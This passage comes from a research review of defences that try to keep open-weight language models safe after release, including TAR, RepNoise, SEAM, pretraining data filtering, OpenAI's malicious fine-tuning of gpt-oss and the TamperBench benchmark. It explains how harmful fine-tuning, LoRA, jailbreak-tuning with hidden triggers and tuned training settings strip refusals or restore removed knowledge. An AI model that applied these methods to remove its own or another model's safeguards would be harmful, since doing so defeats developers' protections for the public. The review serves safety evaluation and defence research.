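TAR lowered general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average, a large loss for a developer whose model competes with others on such scores. In biosecurity, Random Mapping accounted for 7.6 of the 12.6 points lost, so much of the loss came from the unlearning and not from making it durable. Lowering λ_TR to 1 kept general knowledge higher, at 62.5%, but attackers then brought the score on the unlearned knowledge back up to 39.9% on average.

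Protected models could still learn harmless subjects, an ability the SOPHON team had not tested. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous knowledge score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, when an attack failed to recover hazardous knowledge, the attacked model also did badly on general questions. Tamirisa and colleagues considered this the attacker's problem, but acknowledged that an honest user whose data happened to include some hazardous biology could also end up with a poor model.

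TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the protected chatbot complied with 63.9% of jailbreak attempts on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary one. Before any attack, the protected chatbot was easier to jailbreak (31.4% against 14.7%), and its score on a ten-point conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

### RepNoise: scrambling harmful representations

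Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, suspected that safety training leaves harmful capabilities in place and merely routes around them. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information itself and simulates no attacker. It minimises

loss on harmless text + α × noise loss − β × loss on harmful text

The first term preserves ordinary ability, and the last makes the model bad at producing harmful text. The noise loss measures, layer by layer, how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. Activations indistinguishable from noise would hold no information about the text that produced them, so an attacker's training would have little to build on. The team supports this with a proof, based on a simplified model of training, that removing the information minimizes the chance that fine-tuning will turn the released weights into harmful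 ones.

Rosati and colleagues add two requirements to resistance and stability: the defence should also work against harmful examples that the developer did not use, and the model should still be able to learn harmless tasks. They tested resistance by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, then used a classifier to score the results from 0 (harmless) to 1. At three learning rates, the unprotected model scored between 0.72 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model scored 0.12 or 0.13. Without the noise term, the score rose to between 0.70 and 0.77. Extra refusal training did not help either. The comparison is good evidence for the noise term, but the attack data came from the same collection as the data used to build the defence.

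### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Model*, let the attacker's training proceed and try to make the result worthless. Their method, SEAM, exploits the fact that one update changes the model's performance on every task. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful text and g_benign the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. An attacker with learning rate η moves the weights by −η × g_harm, and for a small step this changes the loss on ordinary text by about

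−η × (g_benign · g_harm)

When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on ordinary text goes up. For example, if both gradients have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, and η is 0.1, one step lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.1 and raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.08.

SEAM trains the model to minimize this cosine. It also raises the loss on harmful text, using a logarithm to weaken this effect as the loss grows, and trains on refusals to keep the model stable. The attacker should then end up with either a model that still refuses or one that complies but has lost its general ability.

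The formula describes only small steps near the released weights. After many steps both gradients have changed, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that they still oppose each other. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood a range of attacks, including some designed with the defence in mind. They leave open whether it would withstand an attacker who deliberately protects the model's general ability while training it for harm. This gap is serious because anyone who wants a capable harmful model has a reason to train it that way.

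### The retest of TAR and RepNoise

The main challenge to the 2024 results came from a group at Princeton and Google that included Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 fine-tuning experiment, and Peter Henderson, who had led the work on self-destructing models. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first posted in December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) again attacked the protected models that the two teams had published. They used only fine-tuning, which each team had said its defence would withstand. At the time, TAR's developers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and reported tests against 28 attackers. The retest of TAR used its biosecurity version and attacks of 1,000 steps.

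| What the researchers changed | Result for RepNoise | Result for TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training data, in five runs | At the two higher learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the unprotected model | The worst run restored over 60% accuracy in all three attacks tried; the developers had reported two complete failures and one recovery to about 45% |
| Training software | With a widely used program, as vulnerable as the unprotected model | Attacks became more reliable |
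| Details of the fine-tuning settings | Not reported | A slight change made an unreliable attack succeed consistently |
| Format of the test questions | Not reported | Accuracy of the first published version rose from about 25% to over 45% with no fine-tuning |
| Harmless training data | 100 examples largely restored harmful answers | The harmless texts from TAR's own training largely restored accuracy |

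The change in data order is the smallest of these changes and perhaps the most damaging. RepNoise's original test code turned off shuffling, so every run gave the same result. The developers' figures fell within the range of the new runs, and the researchers could reproduce those for RepNoise by removing the randomness again. But an attacker can easily rerun a failed attack, so the defense's worst run is a better measure of security than a typical one. The researchers also found that 75.3% of the questions in RepNoise's test set appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

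The results with harmless data undermine the claim that either method removes knowledge. A model can't learn hazardous biology from texts that contain none, so if training on them brings the knowledge back, the model must still have had it.

Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR stopped some attacks. The gradients were very large at the start of these attacks, and the first updates probably damaged the weights so badly that the model stopped working. This fits the TAR team's observation that failed attacks also left the model poor at general questions. With settings that kept training stable, the attacker's loss fell smoothly towards zero. TAR may therefore have worked partly by disabling the model during the attack, as SEAM is meant to, and a careful attacker could avoid the damage.

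Even in the original TAR tests, fine-tuning with LoRA largely broke the defence. But LoRA accounted for only two of the 28 attackers, and the headline figure was an average. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be about 28%, which looks like a near-perfect defence even though an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

Retesting supported only more modest claims. TAR makes some attacks less reliable, and Qi and colleagues accept that both methods may make attacks take more effort in some cases.

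### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this and revised their paper. They traced the question-format weakness to a dataset used to preserve general ability, which contained a significant amount of hazardous material. After cleaning the data and retraining, they no longer saw the problem, and the Princeton group confirmed this. However, the group found that the new version was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. TAR also reduced performance on a wider range of general tasks than the developers had tested, and made the model answer some harmful requests that the original chatbot would have refused.

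The developers also found that their first tests had missed the effect of data order because a software library had silently replaced their random settings with a default. The test attacks therefore presented the data only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used in training. Once the developers fixed this, results after 1,000 steps varied widely from run to run, and they now average each result over three runs. The defence still held consistently for 500 steps in nearly all attacks. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and describe tamper resistance as a supplement to other measures, since attackers can eventually get around it.

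### What training against simulated attacks teaches a model

TAR's protection depended closely on which attacks were simulated during its development. An early version failed against attackers who restored accuracy to 58.7% by training on harmless and hazardous data in sequence. When the team added a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulation, accuracy after 500-step attacks fell to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks improved by almost ten points. The team took this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one by one. It also suggests that attacks left out of the simulation may well succeed. The LoRA attacks did, and the simulation had included only attackers who trained all the weights.

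TAR generalised to some extent, because 64 simulated steps gave protection against attacks about eight times as long. But the evidence shows only that a defence trained against simulated attacks can work against similar attacks. The failures of immunized image models after one change to the attacker also suggest that such protection is narrow. Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. The researchers ask developers to state the limits of their defences as precisely, repeat attacks with different random settings, report the worst result, and design attacks for the particular defence.

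Results also depend on when testers stop. With TAR, testers can reach opposite conclusions after 500 and 1,000 steps. *TamperTest*, a testing framework presented at ICLR 2026, addresses this by measuring a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and calculating a single score from the whole attack.

### Later tests of the same defences

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied many defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted the steps an attacker needed to restore hazardous biology knowledge. Rosati was the lead developer of RepNoise, and the results for it were worse than those the Princeton group had published. The table gives the average number of steps and, in brackets, the accuracy reached. GradDiff is an unlearning method that doesn't use simulated attacks.

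| Defence | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| RepNoise | 510 (46.8%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (62.7%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| GradDiff | 510 (44.4%) | 223 (57.4%) | 70 (61.6%) | 50 (62.4%) |
| TAR | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |

Of these four, only TAR held at the lowest learning rate, but attackers choose the rate. At the higher rates, TAR took two to three times as many steps to defeat as RMU and roughly as many as GradDiff, while RepNoise was hardly better than RMU. Sixty-six steps is about an eighth of the 500 that TAR's developers still claim. The difference may partly reflect the newer Llama model or the attack data, but such sensitivity would itself be a weakness in the defence. The paper also proves that a knowledgeable attacker can easily undo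 a broad class of defences that work by slowing training.

All of these tests attacked the models by training them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, from the 2026 ICML conference, argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because users who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that attacks without any training raised the success rate on one set of harmful questions from 2% to 73% for a Llama model with SEAM, from 5% to 28% for one with TAR, and from 13% to 86% for the ordinary chatbot.

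TAR's developers had never claimed that it would stop such attacks, but it held up best against them. SEAM gave little protection, because its penalty applies only when someone trains the model. Kuo and colleagues attribute the failures to harmful knowledge from the model's original training, which the safeguards do not remove.

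## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can remove texts containing dangerous knowledge before training, rather than guard that knowledge after the model has learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch with and without texts on hazardous biology. The team came from the British AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models.

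### The filter

A modern training set contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, so the team sorted them in two stages:

1. A keyword search picks out suspicious documents. The team had a Meta model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had collected. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data, and more than 90% of documents pass at this point.
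2. A classifier reads the rest and estimates the probability that each contains hazardous knowledge. The team built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. The program drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

Running both stages took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

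The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything the keyword search flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase, which contained more scientific and instructional text. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the final phase only and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The classifier's threshold was a probability of about 1%, because the team preferred removing too much to removing too little. At a threshold of 50%, the keyword search and classifier together removed only 0.94% of the main data and 2.02% of the final data.

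Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to reach that total.

### What the filtered models knew

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two versions that are harder to game. One has 868 multiple-choice questions and leaves out those that three other models could answer without seeing the question. The other has 1,076 questions and presents each option to the model separately. The option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice.

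| Filter in main phase, final phase | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers judged separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords, keywords (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, both stages (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages, both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

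The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version but well above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such questions. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter seems to have improved it, though nearly all of that gain comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of hazardous biology. The team stopped training once models reached 50% on the public benchmark, whereas the Llama chatbot used in the TAR experiments scored 70.5%. The filter therefore had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out, and an attacker who fully restored that knowledge would still have a model that is weak in biology.

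### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Fine-tuning on harmless text restored much of what TAR and RepNoise had suppressed, but it can't restore facts that were never in the weights. An attacker has to find texts that contain those facts and train the model on them long enough for it to learn them.

O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning their models on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned no hazardous biology from them. For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a kind of unlearning that trains small added matrices to push a model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction. That safeguard quickly stopped working under fine-tuning.

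For the deliberate attacks, the team fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 hazardous documents for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two attacks changed all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted the attacks more than ten times longer than those with circuit breaking, including a version strengthened by training against simulated changes to the activations. The team left out TAR because it took a lot of compute to run and had done badly in earlier retests. However, the published curves show the average of the four attacks, which can hide one that works, as it did for TAR.

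The test stopped at ten thousand steps, and that much training costs very little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that one full attack costs about $50 in rented computing time, provided the attacker already has the data.

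The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard the data are to get, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the bottleneck for attackers. The WMDP benchmark and its datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and they think collecting good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. But they say nobody knows how good the data must be for an attack to work. An attacker may get by with a cheaper collection.

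### Smaller models, less reassuring numbers

Two later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and in both, removing whole documents gave much weaker protection. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) fine-tuned models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to reach that point as one treated with RMU, the unlearning method that TAR had outperformed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that a filtered model with a billion weights caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly 0.0005% of the amount used to train it.

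These figures may overstate the weakness. Both studies measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and some of the early improvement probably comes from learning their style. O'Brien and colleagues measured how well a model answers questions, which requires knowing the facts. But the gap between 100,000 tokens and 300 million is so wide that 300 million shouldn't be treated as typical of filtering in general.

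Both studies also found ways to strengthen the filter. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, since an otherwise harmless page may contain a few dangerous lines. Models can learn from such fragments, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from quotations scattered through English pages. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, undoing this filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Glarou and Jaggi instead used some of the removed documents to take one training step that made the model worse at predicting medical text after every 50 ordinary steps. Catching up then took about 20 times as many tokens as before. The new total was 2.1 million, which is still only about 0.01% of the original training.

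### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A non-expert would find each question hard without the abstract, which makes the answer obvious. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web, although the team points out that a person with the same search tool could look up the answer without the model. The test also measures only reading comprehension, and a model that can find a fact in an abstract may still be unable to apply it in a laboratory.

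Models with both data filtering and circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. They were also more resistant to direct manipulation of their activations and to prompts that contained worked examples. The combination covered more kinds of attack than either defence alone. However, every defence in the study, including the combination, failed when an attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts.

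The team also tried to teach the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then added the rewritten documents to the final training phase. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often improved the models' scores on the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

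A filtered model still understands what it reads, which can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted researchers and give everyone else the same model without the database.

### Knowledge inferred from harmless science

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model might work out dangerous knowledge by combining harmless facts, for example from general chemistry and optimisation. It gives no measured case, but the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues tests a similar question. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion weights, leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives. At the largest size, predictions for viral proteins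 became clearly worse, while those for other proteins stayed the same.

They then fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viruses also improved, with their correlation to real measurements rising from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model gained more from the same data, so the filter still made a difference, but training on permitted data had restored some of the ability the filter was meant to prevent.

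The researchers restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80 using the viral sequences themselves. Most of these sequences are in public databases, so an attacker could find them easily. Filtering works best when the missing texts are rare or when only an expert would know which ones to collect.

### Harms that don't depend on facts

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. Two groups had trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text, and those models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues attacked one group's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to fine-tune for harm. They hypothesize that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, while a model can become rude or compliant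 without learning any particular fact. This fits the results so far.

Hacking is a difficult case for filtering because attackers and defenders need largely the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists this case as an open question and reports that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for narrower topics within one.

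### The cost to legitimate biology

The strong filter removed about nine times as many documents as the classifier would have at a threshold of 50%, so most of the discarded text was probably harmless. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the original team, acknowledge that the method discards many benign documents. Standard tests may miss the damage because they contain few questions on the specialised biology that a vaccine researcher would ask about.

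Glarou and Jaggi measured how much removing medical documents from the training data also weakens a model in neighbouring subjects. They used the model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions, which is higher when the model gives those answers a lower probability. In their billion-weight model, the removal raised this loss by 1.27 for medicine, by 0.44 for biology (about a third as much) and by 0.03 for general subjects. Rathi and Radford report that removing single words and phrases instead of whole documents does less harm to biology for the same effect on medicine.

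Filters also miss some harmful documents, and a few of these might be enough to teach a large model something dangerous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that addresses this by steering knowledge of one subject into a chosen part of the model, which the developer later deletes. When the data was badly labelled, the method kept more of the wanted knowledge than filtering did while removing the same amount of unwanted knowledge. The tests used biology articles from Wikipedia and a small artificial dataset in two languages.

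### Does it hold for larger models, and who does it?

Among small models, filtering has a greater effect on the larger ones. Rathi and Radford found this in language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest model trained without medical words and phrases was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about a 30th of the computation to match the filtered one. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models and cite another 2026 study that found it in language models with up to 5 billion weights.

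It is less clear whether the protection also lasts longer in larger models. In the protein study, larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover, even as a share of their original training, but Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank as their language models grew. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters.

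Most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Maiwald and colleagues list Llama 3 and Gemma 3 as general models trained on filtered data, and Evo 2 and ESM3-open as biological models whose developers left out many viral sequences. These examples date from 2024 and 2025 and give little indication of how thorough the filters are. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had published exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The Frontier Model Forum says its members currently rely more on safeguards applied after release than on filtering.

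The largest published test of this kind of filtering, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, had a disappointing result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI reused the filters for weapons-related text that it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made this cut, after training both to stop refusing. The two models' biology scores were about the same. But halving some datasets is much milder than removing every document with two suspicious words, so this result is only weak evidence about the method in *Deep Ignorance*.

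### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues acted as a skilled attacker with perhaps a few million dollars' worth of computing time, enough for substantial further training but not for building such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, first rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then made two specialised versions. The biology version was trained to search the web, and its training material included expert questions and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. The hacking version was trained to solve 264 competition puzzles using a command line.

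The researchers measured the results against OpenAI's internal "High" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged that its closed model o3 was below that threshold, so the researchers used o3 as the reference.

- In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web search.
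- In hacking, the extra training produced at most a slight gain. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the exercises in simulated computer networks. The most common failures had little to do with security: the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up too soon.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. This conclusion contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

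This kind of test has an advantage over checking whether a model refuses, because it is designed for the case where the refusals have disappeared. It also works the same way whatever safeguard the developer uses. However, it can prove danger more easily than safety. OpenAI would have known that at least one attacker could reach the threshold if the fine-tuned model had passed it, but the model did not, which shows only that this team failed with these data and tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple, and that they never tried putting the filtered documents back, which might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not.

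When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, it did not fine-tune those models for harm, so it probably underestimated their risk and overstated how much gpt-oss added. That error is on the cautious side. But if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those people can already download, a series of small increases in risk can lead to a very dangerous model without any release failing the test. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

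A test before release also can't account for better tools and training methods that appear later. By March 2026, users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. The result doesn't carry over to newer open-weight models either, such as GLM-5.3 with its Firefox exploits.

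## TamperBench: one test for many defences, and why they wear away

OpenAI attacked gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its filtered models for 10,000 steps, and the TAR paper mostly stopped after 500. These tests are too different to show which approach protects a model best. TamperBench, a benchmark presented in August 2026, puts many models and defences through the same attacks, and none of the defences held. Two other papers from 2026 investigate why defences fail. One traces the failures to a weakness that 15 defences share, and the other proves that a broad class of methods for slowing an attacker's training cannot make a model secure.

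### Why earlier results could not be compared

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) looked at how the developers of four well-known defences had tested them. Of three common ways to measure harmfulness, no two of the four papers had used the same one. The developers also had different attackers in mind. Some were thinking of a provider's fine-tuning service, where a few harmful examples slip through in a customer's data, and others of someone who has the weights and trains only on harmful examples. A defence can do well in the first case and fail badly in the second.

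In their March 2026 review of open-weight models, Casper and colleagues compared what developers claim with what others have confirmed. Papers on new defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When outside teams attacked such models, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. Those that survived more training tended to leave the model with much less general knowledge and fluency.

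One figure is in examples and the other is in steps, and a model usually sees several examples per step. With eight examples per step, 10,000 examples make only 1,250 steps, so part of the gap may disappear when both figures are in the same unit. Hossain and colleagues, whose team includes Casper, repeat the comparison with both figures in steps. TAR's developers first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps and now claim hundreds, so the gap is real for TAR at least.

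Even thousands of steps may not be much of an obstacle, because an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues point out. Few developers test their models against such attacks. As far as the reviewers knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing harmful fine-tuning before release.

### How TamperBench works

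The main experiment covers 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The experiment tampers with each model in nine ways. Six train it on harmful examples, and three of these are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains a model to comply with a certain type of jailbreak. Two others fine-tune it on harmless data, as an ordinary user might, and the last disturbs its internal activations while it runs.

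The retests of TAR showed that an attack can fail just because the attacker picked a bad learning rate. TamperBench therefore runs an automated search of 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all, and reports the most harmful result from each search.

TamperBench measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the tampered model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An answer can sound convincing and still be wrong, so a high score doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

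A trial counts only if the tampered model keeps most of its general ability. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, can fall by at most 10% of its starting value, so a model that began at 45% must still reach 40.5%. Without this rule, the search would often pick broken models. For example, the settings that made Qwen3-8B most harmful after full fine-tuning also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that weak would be little help with anything difficult.

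TamperBench uses only 560 exam questions to save computing time, so a score can easily move by two points through chance. The exam score is still a fair stand-in for other abilities. When it fell by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. StrongREJECT represents other safety tests less well, because increases in its score had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three of them.

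### Every model failed

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack within the ability limit produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights ended with scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The table gives the average score across all models for the six attacks that train on harmful examples.

| Kind of tampering | Average harmfulness afterwards |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
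| Harmful fine-tuning of all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a hidden trigger | 0.79 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in several languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with an unusual style | 0.76 |

The first method uses jailbreaks that give the model a goal that conflicts with refusing, and was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. But plain fine-tuning on harmful examples did nearly as well, so an attacker needs no special technique. Disturbing the activations had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

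Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, to an average of 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The search had picked the settings that did the most damage, so someone adapting a model for an honest purpose would probably weaken it less.

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot that follows instructions and refuses some of them. It could plausibly leave a model with some resistance even after tampering. This seems to have happened in Qwen3, but in Llama 3 the post-trained models ended up more harmful than the base models. The table shows average harmfulness after the malicious attacks, as scored by a second, smaller judge model that generally rates answers lower than the main one does.

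| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The main judge's scores showed the same two patterns, though with almost no difference between the larger Llama models. Hossain and colleagues examined the parts of the score to explain the patterns. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often than the base models and gave poorer answers when they complied. The two kinds of Llama model refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones gave better answers. A base model can therefore seem resistant because it is bad at answering questions, which is no protection against someone willing to train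 it further.

TamperBench also tested two larger models, with 30 trials per attack instead of 40. After harmful fine-tuning with LoRA on only 64 examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 (0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 (0.83 for a smaller Llama model). After jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88, almost the same as the smaller Qwen model. So size alone gave no protection. But these runs covered only one or two attacks on undefended models, so they cannot show whether a defence would work better at that scale.

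### What the defences achieved

For the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the team used weights that the defences' inventors had published. One defence was TAR. The other four train the model to behave safely by manipulating its internal activations: circuit breaking, its extension CRL, and LAT and ReFAT, which both disturb the activations during training. Only CRL and TAR brought any improvement.

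CRL reduced the damage done by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. It made no difference on average against malicious attacks, and its worst case was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness to 0.76, but the protected model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary chatbot. It lost some of those points because it often left out the letter of its chosen answer, and a more lenient grader raised its score to 24%. The ability rule compares each model with its own starting score, so an attacker had to preserve only TAR's 18%, and the lower harmfulness may partly reflect a less capable model.

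The choice of judge also matters. TAR cut average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.76 to 0.41 on the smaller judge's scores, a far larger benefit than the main judge's worst-case figures suggest. The test also measures compliance with harmful requests, on which TAR had already done badly in its developers' own tests.

The team then built seven defences itself, including versions of TAR and CRL, and applied each to three models with 8 billion weights. Four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, but harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

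These results are less reliable than those for the published weights. The researchers used the default settings from each paper, and when they trained a model on CTRL's data without CTRL's method, the model's exam score collapsed in the same way. The data or the settings may therefore have caused the collapse, so the experiment is poor evidence about CTRL itself. T-Vaccine's inventors measured ability only after further fine-tuning for a useful task, so they may not have meant the model to work well before that.

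Some defences did better against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps and data with only 2% harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defences against this attack. Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated harmful step achieves little, lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. With Booster, the Llama-3 base model still scored 0.41. A version of TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full LoRA attack, all these models still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82. Such methods may therefore be worth using in a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit training and filter out most of the harmful data, though they are no use once the weights are public.

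TamperBench tests whether models refuse, so its results do not apply to models that never learned the dangerous knowledge in the first place.

### Why a defence wears away under longer training

A developer has to choose a defence before releasing the weights, and the attacker sees the result before deciding how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues argue in *A Few Steps Further* (first posted in May 2026) that this order explains most of the failures. They examined 15 defences and found that each prepares the model for an attacker with some built-in limit.

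The defences have one of two aims. "Anchoring" defences, such as TAR and RepNoise, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences, such as SEAM, let the attacker succeed at the harmful task but make the model's general ability collapse. The researchers found that the defences pursue these aims through four forms of training objective.

| What the training objective protects | Where the protection may end | Examples |
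|---|---|---|
| Refusals, under any disturbance up to a certain size | When training has changed the model by more than that | Vaccine, VAA |
| The absence of harmful information from the activations | When training has built new activations that hold it | RepNoise |
| A wanted behaviour after a short simulated attack | When the real attack is longer or different | TAR, Booster, CTRAP, self-destructing models |
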